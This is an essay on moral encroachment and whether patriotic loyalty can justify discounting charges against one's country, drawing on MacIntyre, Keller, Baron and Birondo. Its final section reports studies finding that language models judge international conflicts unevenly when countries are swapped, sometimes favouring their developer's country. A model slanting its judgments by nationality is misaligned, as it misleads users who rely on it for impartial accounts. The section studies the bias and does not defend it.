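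Rima Basu distinguishes moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations bear on whether a belief is justified, from the claim that a belief can wrong someone. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) quote Basu and Mark Schroeder's example of the second claim. A recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, gets through a reception without a drink, but the guest speaker spills wine on his sleeve. When he comes home, his wife smells it, and he can see that she thinks he has been drinking. He may feel that she owes him an apology, even if she says nothing and the smell is evidence that he drank.

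### Stakes and bribes

Quanbeck and Worsnip use the term "reasons pragmatism" for a different claim, that a belief's usefulness is itself a reason to hold it. They illustrate it with a demon who will torture your family for eternity unless you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. A reasons pragmatist can say you have an excellent reason to believe this. Most defenders of encroachment want to say that the threat leaves the belief as unjustified as ever. In their view, stakes determine how strong the evidence has to be, but the belief still needs evidence.

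But they find it hard to explain why a bounced cheque should count when a demon's reward does not. Worsnip has argued that each of the most promising principles lets in some kind of bribe or threat. Fritz, in *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, calls this sort of problem the central challenge for moral encroachment. One natural suggestion is that the bounced cheque is a harm that comes from being wrong, while the demon rewards the belief whether it is true or false. This can't be the whole answer, since a demon could threaten to punish only mistakes, but it helps to sort a patriot's reasons.

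A patriot might say that she would wrong her soldiers if she falsely believed they had fired first. That wrong depends on her belief being false. She might also say that believing them guilty would weaken solidarity among her compatriots, but a true belief could weaken it just as much as a false one. Solidarity then works like a bribe, because the country benefits from her not believing the charge, whatever happened at the border. If she lets solidarity raise the standard of evidence for believing the charge, she will have trouble explaining why the demon's threat should not raise it too.

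### How much evidence does guilt need?

The patriot's best argument therefore concerns false accusation. The soldiers at the border post were risking their lives for her, and some died. If she falsely believes they started the fighting, she wrongs them and may lead others to distrust them. So she needs more evidence for this belief than for a belief about the weather that day.

We can work out how much more with a simple calculation. Let F be the loss from believing that her army fired first when it did not, and M the loss from not believing it when it did. If her credence that it fired first is p, her expected loss is (1 − p) × F if she believes the charge and p × M if she does not. Believing has the lower expected loss when p is greater than F/(F + M), which we can call the bar for belief. The analyst, after honestly weighing three reports, has a credence of two-thirds.

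| Cost of a false charge (F) | Cost of a missed truth (M) | Bar for believing guilt | Expected cost of believing | Expected cost of not believing | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 1 | 1.33 | Believe the charge |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 3 | 0.67 | Suspend judgment |

To meet the higher bar she would need six such reports, since a fourth would raise her credence to 80%, a fifth to 89% and a sixth to 94%. Until then she can agree with a neutral reader about how strong the evidence is and still decline to believe the charge. She need not be in bad faith, because she can state her credence and explain why she is withholding belief.

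However, this only allows her to doubt. Raising the bar for guilt leaves her credence that her army is innocent at one-third. To believe in its innocence, she would need a bar for that belief of less than one-third. The formula would set that bar at 20% if wrongly clearing the army had a badness of 1 and failing to recognise its innocence had a badness of 4. But then she would believe something she thought twice as likely to be false as true. Quanbeck and Worsnip are inclined to say that nobody may believe a claim if their credence in it is 0.5 or below. If that is right, high stakes could never justify her in believing that her soldiers didn't fire first.

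Encroachment can do slightly more for a patriot whose evidence is already favourable. Some of its defenders think that justified belief requires less confidence when failing to believe would have a serious downside. After the first report, the analyst was still 67% confident that her army was innocent. If justified belief usually required 80% confidence, and what she owed the soldiers lowered that to 60%, she could then justifiably believe the army innocent. After the second report her confidence was 50%, so she would have to give up that belief.

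Keller's patriot could not protect her belief that her country is good at its core for long by suspending judgment on each charge against it. Suppose that her army faces three unrelated charges, each with a two-in-three chance of being true, and that she believes a charge only if she is at least 90% confident in it. She would believe none of the three. But the chance that all three are false is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 27, so she should be 96% confident that at least one is true. She would have to believe that her army had done at least one of these things, without believing that it had done any particular one. With ten such charges, the chance that all were false would be about 1 in 59,000.

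### The victims have a stake too

The 90% bar depends on the assumption that it matters very little if a patriot fails to believe a true charge. Babic and Johnson King show how such assumptions can go wrong. In their main example, a student tells her professor that another student sexually assaulted her. The professor has a moral reason to be slow to believe that someone committed a serious crime. She also has a moral reason to believe the woman, because people have so often ignored such complaints. Suspending judgment carries a moral risk too, since the professor would still not have believed her. So it is unclear whether the moral stakes raise the bar or lower it.

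If an army shells a village, the survivors are in much the same position as the student. A patriot who reserves judgment for years out of fairness to the gunners may be wronging the villagers. Suppose they get neither compensation nor an apology while her compatriots remain unconvinced, so that the harm of failing to believe a true charge is 6 instead of 1. If the harm of believing a false charge is still 9, the credence needed for belief falls to 9/15, or 60%, and someone with a credence of two-thirds should believe the charge.

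Babic and Johnson King also argue that people who are completely undecided between two such considerations often act like people who care about neither. They call this vice "moral spinelessness". Someone who has said for twenty years that the shelling was complicated may have it, even if she sincerely feels torn.

A patriot might reply that loyalty entitles her to give her compatriots' interests extra weight, as the analyst did when deciding whether to contest the charge. Suppose a false charge would do 3 units of harm to her soldiers, a missed truth would do 2 units of harm to foreign victims, and the charge is two-thirds likely to be true. If she triples the first figure, the probability she requires for belief rises from 60% to 82%, so she suspends judgment. An analyst across the border who triples the second figure instead requires only 33%, so he should believe the charge, even if nobody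 may believe a claim at 50% or below. They would agree about every report and every probability, but their nationalities would determine which of them was justified in believing the charge.

A defender of moral encroachment should be reluctant to accept this. The patriot may owe her own soldiers some extra trust, as the man's wife owes him more than a stranger would. But the villagers' claim to be believed doesn't come from a special relationship with her, so it is hard to see why her relationship with the gunners should weaken it. In the border clash, the foreign soldiers have the same complaint as her own if she wrongly believes they started it. If she needs 90% confidence to blame either army, she can't blame the neighbour's while her own is more likely to have started the clash.

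### Can a belief wrong a country?

The patriot might say that she would wrong her country, and not only its soldiers. As a rough test of whether a belief wrongs someone directly, Goodsell and Hawthorne ask whether that person would rightly be offended to learn of it. A country can't be offended, though its people can. If someone wrongly believes that a border unit fired first, the soldiers at the post and their officers have a real complaint, but a cook in a barracks three hundred kilometres away has little to complain of. So the belief may wrong only a few dozen people rather than the whole country.

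Schroeder instead holds that a belief wrongs a person if it falsely understates her contribution as an agent. This might seem to suit patriots who want to defend their country's founders. Goodsell and Hawthorne test the account on King Cheng of the ancient Chinese state of Zhou. They imagine that he had to fight hard to succeed his father, but that conspirators falsified the manuscripts to make it look easy. A historian who trusts the manuscripts then falsely diminishes the king. Since Schroeder holds that beliefs that wrong people are never epistemically impeccable, the historian's belief could not be justified, however good her sources were, which seems absurd. Applied to national history, the principle would also mean that a mistake that flattered the founders could be justified but one that belittled them never could. Keller's patriot is already inclined toward flattering mistakes.

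In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre deny that we wrong people by what we believe about them. They point out that moral encroachment can explain part of our reaction to cases like the wine stain without that idea. Whether a man is drinking again matters far more to his marriage than whether he is biting his nails again, so his wife may need better evidence to believe that he is drinking. A patriot could likewise say that she needs better evidence to believe that her country committed a massacre, without claiming that her country has feelings. But if she needs better evidence because the question matters so much, then how much it matters to the survivors should count too.

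Even if people have a right not to be thought ill of, they may be able to lose it. *Are Stereotypers Wronged When Stereotyped?* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2026) discusses whether such rights can be defeated. For example, a defence ministry that lied about the last two border clashes has little ground to complain if people doubt its account of a third.

### What if stakes affect credence?

Raising the bar for belief can't justify a flattering belief, because the analyst still has a credence of two-thirds that the soldiers fired first. But some philosophers think that stakes can affect credence as well. Fritz and Jackson (2021) argue that the main arguments for letting a belief's moral stakes bear on whether it is justified apply equally to credences. If the wife of the man with wine on his sleeve told him that she didn't believe he had been drinking but was 85% sure of it, he would probably still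 be hurt. If believing that the soldiers fired first wrongs them, a credence of two-thirds may wrong them too.

Babic and Johnson King have a mathematical model of how this could work. Suppose a patriot has a record of earlier charges against her army and wants to estimate the chance that a new one is true. Before looking at the record, she chooses two numbers, α and β, and reasons as if she had already seen α true charges and β false ones. If t of the n recorded charges proved true, her credence that the new charge is true is (α + t)/(α + β + n). The more she worries about false accusations, the smaller she makes α.

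Suppose investigators examined ten earlier charges and found seven true. If she sets α and β both at 1, her credence in the new charge is 8/12, or two-thirds. If she dreads false accusations and sets α at 1 and β at 9, it is 8/20, or 40%. She is then 60% confident that her army is innocent, and might justifiably believe it, so this version does escape the limit. She can also deny that she has tampered with a neutral method, since on this model treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad is itself a value judgment.

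Her advantage shrinks as the record grows. If seventy of a hundred charges had proved true, the two starting points would give 70% and 65%, and she could no longer think her army probably innocent. She would have to start out much more stubborn, for example with an α of 10 and a β of 90, to get back to 40%.

It also matters who uses the figure. Babic and Johnson King mention weather forecasters who hedge their predictions because missing a hurricane would be a disaster, while a false alarm would only be a nuisance. If a mayor mistakes a hedged forecast for a plain estimate and adds his own safety margin, the same danger is counted twice, much as the biased analyst counted her loyalty twice.

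Goodsell and Hawthorne object that we can't judge one person more generously without judging others less generously. In their example, Victor is visiting a company where he knows that 10 of the 1,000 women are managers. He hears one of the women, Joan, talking outside his room. If he generously puts the chance that she is a manager at 30%, he has to put it below 1% for some of the others, because his credences must still average 1%. This is unfair to women he happens not to have heard. The unfairness is easier to see with only two armies at the border, because if the patriot is 60% confident that her army didn't fire first, she is 60% confident that the neighbour's did.

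They also consider what happens if Victor doesn't know how many women are managers, picks 300 names apparently at random, and learns that none is a manager. If 100 of the 1,000 women were managers, the chance of this would be about 1 in 100 million billion. So he can go on thinking that there are many only if he suspects that something was wrong with the selection, which they call conspiratorial thinking. Similarly, suppose inspectors went through a random sample of an army's files and found crime after crime. A patriot who kept her generous estimate of that army would have to suspect the inspectors.

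In Stanley's version, stakes affect even the probability of a claim, because he takes our evidence to be whatever we know and thinks we know less when more is at stake. Fantl and McGrath find this hard to accept. Being offered a very large bet that a die will land on six does not make a six any less likely. It is just as hard to see how a question's growing importance could make it less likely that an army fired first.

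### Acting and inquiring

An evidentialist can explain all these cases without changing the standard for belief. Keith has equally good evidence about the bank in both versions, but when the cheque might bounce, he shouldn't act on that evidence without confirming it. The woman at the Cosmos Club should not have ordered a man without a uniform to fetch her coat, whatever she believed about his job. To separate the belief from the behaviour, Goodsell and Hawthorne imagine a union organiser at a similar club. She belongs to a marginalised ethnic group, and people from that group at the club are nearly always staff. She mistakes an eminent scholar from the group for an employee and introduces herself, hoping to promote the union. Her mistake rests on the same kind of statistics, but it is far from clear that she has wronged him.

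Fantl and McGrath would reply that people do not separate belief from action like this. Someone deciding whether to walk across a frozen pond doesn't weigh the fact that the ice will hold her against the chance that it won't. If she knew it would hold, it would be strange to ignore this when deciding where to walk. That seems true of how we ordinarily think, but the analyst can simply tell the minister that there is a two-thirds chance their army fired first. The minister may reasonably order the unit to hold its fire tonight but wait for better evidence before he punishes the commander, so no single standard of evidence for believing the charge would suit both decisions.

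Quanbeck and Worsnip take a position in between. They imagine two Manchester City fans, Liam and Noel, who both put the chance that their team will beat Norwich at 0.9. Liam believes that City will win, while the cautious Noel suspends judgment, and neither misreads the evidence. When the evidence permits both attitudes, practical and moral considerations can settle which one a person ought to have, though they don't change what the evidence justifies. If a two-thirds credence in her soldiers' guilt is in this permissive range, the analyst may suspend judgment for their sake. She still may not believe them innocent with a credence of only one-third in their innocence, so this view allows her no more than raising the bar for belief would.

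Whichever view is right, high stakes are a reason to find out more. Keith says that he doesn't know the bank will be open on Saturday and that he had better go in and make sure. Defenders of encroachment likewise usually advise suspending judgment until one has better evidence. A patriot who says that the charge is too serious to believe on three reports should therefore want a fourth, and should want it just as much if it is likely to confirm the other three. If she suspends judgment and never asks about the matter again, it is hard to believe that the stakes were her reason.

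## May a nation's founding project be exempt from criticism?

If a patriot says that a charge against her army is too serious to believe without better evidence, we can expect her to look for that evidence. Alasdair MacIntyre described patriots who may condemn their government and its wars as harshly as anyone, but who openly exempt their loyalty to the nation itself from such inquiry. Such a patriot may escape Keller's charge of bad faith, because she seems to conceal nothing.

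MacIntyre set out the case for these patriots in his lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, but said he was clarifying a dispute and would not offer good reasons for taking either side. Birondo's *Patriotism and Character* quotes Igor Primoratz's remark that anyone who knows MacIntyre's book *After Virtue* will doubt his neutrality and read the lecture as a defence of patriotism.

### Learning morality from a community

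MacIntyre begins with the view of morality he calls liberal. On this view, to judge morally is to judge as any rational person would, whatever her interests, affections or place in society. Who taught her morality matters no more than who taught her mathematics. Patriotism then looks like a vice, because it lets where she happened to be born decide what she ought to do.

Liberals can allow patriotism within limits set by impartial morality, but MacIntyre says that critics of this limited patriotism find it "emasculated", because it gives way to impartial morality just when loyalty matters. Suppose two communities each need the same river valley to survive. Impartial morality gives equal weight to everyone who needs the valley, but a patriot tries to get it for her own people and may be willing to go to war for it.

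The case for patriotism rests on a different view, that we learn morality from a particular community, in that community's own form. Many societies teach children to honour their parents, but they disagree about what honouring involves, and even about what a father is. The goods that justify moral rules are also particular. A farmer who keeps her village's rules about sharing water gains peace with her own neighbours rather than the goods of social life in general. And because moral rules are hard to keep, most of us need people who expect us to keep them and help us when we weaken.

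If all this is true, someone cut off from her community is likely to lose her hold on moral standards. Loyalty to the community is then a condition of being moral, and patriotism is a central virtue. MacIntyre says that this conclusion depends on whether these claims are true, and that his argument so far doesn't settle whether they are.

MacIntyre adds that each of us understands her life as a story within larger stories, such as that of a family, a farm or a country. Suppose a German born in 1960 asks why her taxes should go to people her grandparents' generation persecuted. She may see no reason if she thinks of herself only as an individual, but if her life is part of Germany's history, she has inherited the country's debts along with its benefits. MacIntyre's patriot thinks that someone who ignores her country's history will not know what she owes to others or what they owe to her.

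### What the patriot does not question

The patriot exempts from criticism what MacIntyre calls "the nation conceived as a project". People began this project in the past and created a distinctive moral community with a claim to govern itself. The patriot feels responsible for continuing the project and supports a government, or even a form of government, only as long as it serves that project. Garibaldi could therefore be a patriot of an Italy that did not yet exist, and the Poles of the 1860s could be patriots of a Poland that had lost its independence.

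The liberal objects that if we refuse to examine a fundamental belief, we accept it whether or not it is justified, which is "a fundamentally irrational attitude". In MacIntyre's lecture this phrase is part of the liberal's accusation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as his own concession. He does concede nearly as much. He says the patriot cannot deny that something is permanently exempt from criticism, and that pointing out how little is exempt answers only part of the charge. He also accepts outright that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger".

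### Adam von Trott

MacIntyre illustrates the danger with Adam von Trott, a German lawyer who had studied at Oxford. According to von Krusenstjern and Janßen's *Adam von Trott zu Solz*, he opposed the Nazis from the beginning and worked closely with Claus von Stauffenberg on the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. The Nazis hanged Trott that August.

As MacIntyre tells it, von Trott wanted to replace Hitler from within rather than work for a defeat that would destroy the Germany founded in 1871. But he had to appear loyal to the Nazis, and he could not strengthen his country's cause without strengthening theirs. MacIntyre admits that people usually disagree about what is best for mankind. He chose this case because hardly anyone would now deny that overthrowing Nazi Germany was in mankind's best interests.

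Fest's *Adam von Trott* (1998) describes the disguise. Von Trott joined the Nazi party at about the time he entered the Foreign Office in 1940, and he wore the party badge at work. Many people thought he had finally revealed his real loyalties. When the British foreign secretary Anthony Eden complained that men like him would not make the sacrifice their convictions required and resign, the politician Stafford Cripps replied that von Trott had made a far greater sacrifice by going back to Germany to fight for what he believed in.

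Cripps had a point, because we don't know that von Trott would have done Hitler more harm from New York. It is therefore not clear that his patriotism made him act against the interests of mankind. He also may not have been the kind of patriot MacIntyre describes. According to Standpoint's *A Bold Voice at a Miserable Time*, he noted at 19 that there must be something greater than the nation, and he later hoped Germany would be embedded in a European framework. Someone who thinks this has a standard by which he could judge the nation's project too.

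### Would anyone die for impartiality?

MacIntyre thinks liberal morality is dangerous as well, because it encourages people to question the ties that hold a society together. Suppose two towns share a river, and in a drought the upstream town would do better to keep all the water. A liberal can tell the people upstream that sharing is fair, but MacIntyre doubts that liberals can explain why anyone should put fairness before her own interests. A patriot can tell them to share because the people downstream are their compatriots.

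The difficulty is greatest in an army. MacIntyre argues that almost every state needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first deciding for themselves, by a neutral standard, whether their country is in the right. He concludes that good soldiers cannot be liberals, and that a liberal state survives only because enough of its young people reject liberal morality.

This goes too far. A liberal could have impartial reasons to join an army whose soldiers do not vote on each campaign, if a country could not protect anyone without such an army. She could also set limits in advance. Since 1956, for example, German law has forbidden soldiers to obey an order that would make them commit a crime. That rule concerns how soldiers fight, not whether the war is just, so it doesn't fully answer MacIntyre. But it shows that an army can demand obedience and still let soldiers use some judgment.

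### Is an open exemption bad faith?

Keller's patriot must hide from herself that loyalty has shaped her beliefs, whereas MacIntyre's patriot can say openly, "I criticise our governments, but my loyalty to this nation is not up for review." This may be irrational, but it isn't self-deception. Similarly, a judge who has sworn to uphold the constitution does not ask in each case whether the country should have a different one, and everyone in court knows this.

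It matters, though, whether the patriot exempts a commitment or a belief. She can be committed to carrying on the project without having an opinion of its worth. But if she also believes the project is good, she can't cite that belief in the project's favour while admitting that she refuses to examine the belief. Costa lists founding principles among the merits Keller's patriot needs to find, and those principles are very close to what MacIntyre means by the project. MacIntyre also thinks merits partly support a patriot's loyalty, so his patriot probably does have some belief of this kind. If so, she has the motive Keller describes to protect it.

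Even if the patriot is merely committed to the project, she has to decide what it is. The judge may be open about her oath and still often find that the constitution says what she would like it to say. Similarly, a patriot who never questions the project can protect it by deciding that anything wicked was never part of it.

### Which crimes belong to the project?

MacIntyre gives an example of how a patriot might use her nation's own standards to condemn a crime. Many Jewish veterans of the First World War held the Iron Cross, a medal awarded for devotion to Germany. To persecute these men, the Nazis had to repudiate a German standard of excellence, so a German patriot could condemn the persecution without appealing to any foreign or universal standard.

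But in 1916, after antisemites had accused Jews of avoiding the front, the Prussian War Ministry ordered a count of the Jews in the same army. A patriot may be right that the medals were part of the German project and the count was a departure from it, but she needs a reason other than preferring the medals.

Von Trott himself made a mistake of roughly this kind. In February 1934 he wrote to the *Manchester Guardian* to dispute reports about the persecution of Jews and the bias of German courts, because the reports did not match his experience as a lawyer in Hesse. *Standpoint* reports that the newspaper cut the letter and printed it under the headline "Anti-Semitism Denied". According to his biographer, he had wanted to defend the Germans who still kept to the old legal standards, but regretted the letter as soon as he had written it. In a 1999 letter to *The New York Review of Books*, two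 of his friends called what he wrote "hasty and unwise" and said he tried to withdraw it before publication.

Calling this bad faith would be unfair, since von Trott was reporting what he had seen and soon reconsidered. But it shows how easily a patriot can treat the decent people he knows as the real country. If a foreign lawyer had vouched for his own country's courts based on one province, von Trott might well have asked about the others.

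The project's borders were no clearer than its principles. Fest recounts that in 1939 Maurice Bowra, a friend of von Trott's from Oxford, asked him whether the German opposition would give back the lands Hitler had taken. Von Trott seems to have answered badly, and Bowra told him to leave. Von Trott could not have found an answer in loyalty to the Germany of 1871. That Germany did not include Vienna or Prague, but it did include Posen and Alsace, which had since gone to Poland and France.

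A patriot could test herself by asking whether she uses the same rule to decide which creditable and which shameful things belong to the founding project. The American constitution of 1787 guaranteed jury trials for crimes and required free states to hand back escaped slaves. An American who says that only the guarantee belonged to the project can reasonably point out that later generations kept juries and abolished slavery. But then she should also count whatever else later generations kept, including most of the land that settlers took from Indigenous peoples. If she then appeals to what the founders wrote instead, she is changing the rule to get the answer she wants.

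The test is especially hard for people whose nation claims to stand for morality. MacIntyre mentions Robespierre, who proclaimed that the Revolution had made France's cause the same as that of human rights, and thinks many Americans came to see their own country similarly. People who define their nation's project as justice cannot count any injustice as part of it, whatever the historical record shows.

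MacIntyre offers two safeguards. One is that patriotism becomes irrational, from any point of view, if a nation has disowned its true history or replaced it with a largely fictitious one. His patriot therefore needs the truth about the past to know what reparations she owes and whether she should be a patriot at all. But this also gives her a reason to avoid the truth, because she could lose her patriotism if she learned that her nation's account of its history was false.

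The other is that a patriot may one day have to choose between the claims of the project and the morality she learned from her community. This is hard to reconcile with MacIntyre's statement that her allegiance to the project is unconditional. If she may choose morality, the project is open to criticism. That would make her position more reasonable, and much closer to that of the liberals who MacIntyre says cannot be real patriots.

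### Does the nation teach us morality?

Stephen Nathanson objected in 1989 that even if we owe loyalty to the community that taught us morality, that community may not be the nation. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that we might have learned it from our family, town or religion. For example, a girl who grows up in a Mennonite village in Paraguay may learn there that killing is always wrong. If the army calls up her brother, loyalty to the community that taught her morality gives her a reason to help him refuse.

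MacIntyre could answer that the village is part of a larger whole. In his lecture, he describes a hierarchy of loyalties that starts with kin and the local community, and he says that moral rules are closely tied to institutions, many of which are national. National law, for example, helps determine what a marriage is and who must support an ageing parent. But this shows only that the nation contributes to her moral education, not that it should come first when it disagrees with the village.

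MacIntyre seems to have moved towards Nathanson's position. According to *MacIntyre, Aquinas, and Politics* (2009), he came to defend a politics of the common good that exists only in local communities. He had already said in the lecture that modern bureaucratic states tend to reduce nations to arrangements of mutual self-interest, in which patriotism is only an imitation. He later said, in a passage quoted in Old Life's *Soldiers Who Die*, that laying down one's life for the modern nation-state is "like being asked to die for the telephone company". If he is right, his defence of patriotism applies to few of the countries that now ask their citizens to be patriotic.

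Keller (2007), in *Communitarian arguments for the importance of loyalty*, rejects the wider outlook behind the lecture. Communitarians, as he defines them, think that belonging to a community is vital to having moral standards and being moved by them, and that liberal theory neglects this. He finds none of their four main arguments for loyalty persuasive. Kleinig lists them in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews:

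- Our communities make us who we are, so we would be alienated from ourselves if we were disloyal to them.
- Our moral awareness develops within a community, so without loyalty to it our morality would collapse.
- People who lack loyalty to their communities tend to be alienated from themselves and from others.
- Morality simply is loyalty to other people as fellow members of some group.

MacIntyre's lecture relies mostly on the threat of moral collapse, and emigrants are good evidence against that threat. Many people leave a country, stop caring about its project and still keep their promises. MacIntyre can reply that they have joined another community, which now sustains them. That may be so, but it shows only that people need some community, not that they must be loyal to the one that raised them, let alone exempt its project from criticism.

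Kleinig thinks some of the four arguments would have been stronger if Keller had treated loyalty as perseverance rather than mainly as an emotional attachment. The argument from moral collapse is more plausible on that account. A village where everyone dropped their obligations as soon as they became inconvenient could hardly teach a child to keep her word. But people can persevere with a community and still question anything about it, including how it began.

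### Baron's dilemma

In *Patriotism and 'Liberal' Morality*, Marcia Baron tries to show that patriotism needs no such exemption. She develops a kind of patriotism that is full of particular attachments but still consistent with impartial morality. As Birondo explains, she separates what we do from how we justify it. Suppose a town expects parents to pack lunch for their own children first. The practice is partial, but an impartial observer could approve of it because every child gets fed. Favouring one's country could be justified in the same way if an impartial observer could approve of that too.

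She also argues that MacIntyre's patriot faces a dilemma. If the patriot may consider only what is good for her country, she ignores the harm it does to foreigners, and patriotism is not a virtue. If she may weigh that harm against her country's interests, she needs a standpoint outside her community, which is the impartial morality that MacIntyre opposed to patriotism.

MacIntyre's best reply is probably that a community's own morality can include concern for outsiders. In his lecture, he allows that a nation may see its mission as extending to others a justice that began at home. He also leaves open whether patriotism might be combined with a universal moral law of another kind, such as Thomas Aquinas's natural law, which would limit and correct it. But if that law can correct the patriot, it must also be able to correct her nation's project, which would then no longer be exempt from criticism.

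### The patriot who wants honest histories

Birondo looks for a position between MacIntyre's and Baron's by modelling patriotism on Aristotle's account of the best kind of friendship. Such friends wish each other well because each sees good in the other's character. A good person helps her friend before a stranger, but her sense of justice stops her from giving him a job that someone else deserves more. If he becomes cruel, she tries to help him recover, and if she can't, she may end the friendship.

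Patriotism isn't literally a friendship, since a country does not return anyone's affection. Birondo thinks it is a virtue when a good person has it towards a reasonably good country. On this view, the patriot's other virtues limit what she will do for her country, and she cannot remain loyal to one that is incurably unjust. So nothing about the country, including its founding project, is permanently exempt from her judgment.

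Birondo answers Baron's dilemma by arguing that this patriot does take foreigners into account, but from within her own character rather than from a neutral standpoint. One worry is that such a person cannot see the injustices her whole society takes for granted. Aristotle, for example, thought that some people were slaves by nature. But he also mentions contemporaries who held that slavery was contrary to nature, so a Greek could have found this criticism within Greece, though whether he listened to it would have depended on how much he wanted to know.

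Birondo therefore insists that virtuous patriotism is incompatible with wilful ignorance. His examples come from the sociologist Francesco Duina, who interviewed poor Americans about their love of their country. A Vietnam veteran in Montana believed that Vietnam was still divided, as Korea is. He may just have been mistaken. But when Duina suggested to a woman called Katie that the poor receive more help in Canada and Europe, she answered, "No, I don't believe it, I don't believe it!" She didn't ask where he had got the idea. Birondo thinks that some such ignorance is culpable, because it comes from a wish not to learn. A virtuous patriot would seek out honest histories of her country and accurate accounts of what it does now.

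Birondo describes the patriot we should want, but he doesn't show that patriots tend to be like her. He makes loyalty depend on the country's being good, so, as Keller says, anyone who wants to stay loyal has a motive to believe that it is. Birondo's patriot resists this temptation because he stipulates that she has other virtues. Keller could agree and say that her honesty protects her from the bad faith her patriotism encourages.

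MacIntyre's view of identity suggests why many people find it so hard to resist. Another of the Americans Duina interviewed said that if she stopped believing in the United States, she would stop believing in herself. If MacIntyre is right that her life is part of her country's story, she has more reason than most people to find out whether the story is true, though she would also lose more if it turned out to be false.

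## Do language models favour particular countries, and where does the bias come from?

When people ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which side was in the right in a conflict, the answers can depend on which countries were fighting. This happens even though the models have not spent a lifetime in any country, unlike a woman whose belief in herself depends on her belief in the country where she has always lived. The models learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text.

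Researchers test for this bias by asking a model the same question twice, with the countries swapped the second time. One could test the analyst who discounted reports about her own army in the same way, but the test works better on a model because it can answer the second version without remembering the first.

### The same crime with the countries swapped

For *Poli-Bias* (2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law at another's expense. They gave each scenario to seven models twice, with the countries' roles reversed the second time, and asked for a legal classification, a severity rating or a defence of one side. Another AI system then compared 5,600 pairs of answers and scored each pair from 0 to 15 for how unequally it treated the two countries.

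Any two long answers differ a little, and even rewording the first line of the prompt without changing the countries produced an average score of about 2.5. The researchers therefore compared countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, with invented countries and with pairs like France and Germany. All seven models were less even-handed about the contested pairs, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The extra unevenness was mostly in loaded wording, who was blamed and how serious the harm sounded.

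Two versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, treated countries more unevenly in scenarios involving China than in other contested pairs, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. For the other models this gap was at most 0.55. In 22% of contested pairs, one of the Qwen models also rejected the scenario as false or implausible for only one of the two countries. This resembles the behaviour of the man who remembered a newspaper's mistakes only when it accused his own army. It need not be bias, though, since some countries are more likely than others to do certain things, and an honest reader would consider that when judging whether a scenario is plausible.

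When the seven models' answers favoured either the United States or China, they favoured the United States 76% of the time. Three of the models are Chinese, so the models did not simply side with their makers. But in a smaller sample, hiding the countries' names from the AI judge cut the American share from 79% to 54%, so part of the apparent preference for the United States may come from the judge.

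### Before and after post-training

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. Pre-training on a vast body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's attempts. Researchers had generally assumed that national bias comes from the pre-training text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested this by comparing base and chat versions of models from seven laboratories.

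In one of Bladon and Bent's scenarios, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down and kills the crew. One country says the entry was a navigation error and the other says it was deliberate. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent recorded the probability the model gave to each answer and averaged over both orders of the names. They did this for all 28 pairings of eight countries, in English, French and Chinese. A model that really prefers one country should pick it for one question and its opponent for the other, so they kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two answers usually differed.

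For the four Chinese laboratories, the average odds on China in English were as follows.

| Model | Odds on China before post-training | Odds on China after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | 0.86 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Zhipu's GLM 4 | 0.23 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 | 0.78 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 01.AI's Yi 1.5 | 0.63 to 1 | 0.49 to 1 |

Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models towards China. It moved all three Western models (from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral) away from China, cutting their odds of favouring it to between a half and an eighth of what they had been. So six of the seven models shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's country or region. But the Western result shows only that those models came to favour China less, not that they favour the United States or France.

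Seven coin tosses would split six to one or more unevenly about one time in eight. The result looks less like chance given the size of the shifts, but only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. It preferred China overwhelmingly to Japan and the United States, at nearly 80 to 1, and slightly to Indonesia, at about 2 to 1. This preference was no stronger on sensitive subjects such as sovereignty than on routine ones such as trade.

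Mistral's model favoured France only when the researchers wrote to it in French. The odds were about 4 to 1 against France in English and 1.6 to 1 in its favour in French. Two other results weaken this as evidence that a French model favours its own country. In English, the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers combined, so the English odds cover only a small part of what it might have said. Google's model, prompted in French, favoured France slightly more than Mistral's did.

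A base model with even odds on a forced choice may have no preference, or may have one that this kind of question doesn't reveal. A model may also behave differently when it doesn't have to answer in one letter. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen give a brief explanation before choosing, it picked China only about half the time, and the underlying odds on China fell from 18:1 to about 2:1. The models were small, and the scenarios left out Taiwan and Tiananmen, where Chinese developers' preferences are probably strongest. The results also don't show whether Alibaba intended this preference or produced it by accident while training the model to be helpful.

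A larger study found no link between a model's bias and its developer's country. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities. When the request set the American side against the Chinese side, the models refused slightly less often if the person who would lose power was on the American side. The raw refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and American and Chinese models leaned the same way. Both studies may be right, because helping someone is different from judging who was justified, but together they make it unsafe to infer a model's bias from its developer's country.

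### What the training text contributes

Bladon and Bent's title goes further than their evidence, because training text matters too. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments already influence models by controlling the media that supplies their training text. In the languages of countries with less media freedom, models gave answers more favourable to those countries' governments. This is only a correlation, but *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that the same researchers also found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed experimentally that further pre-training on it made models more favourable to China's government.

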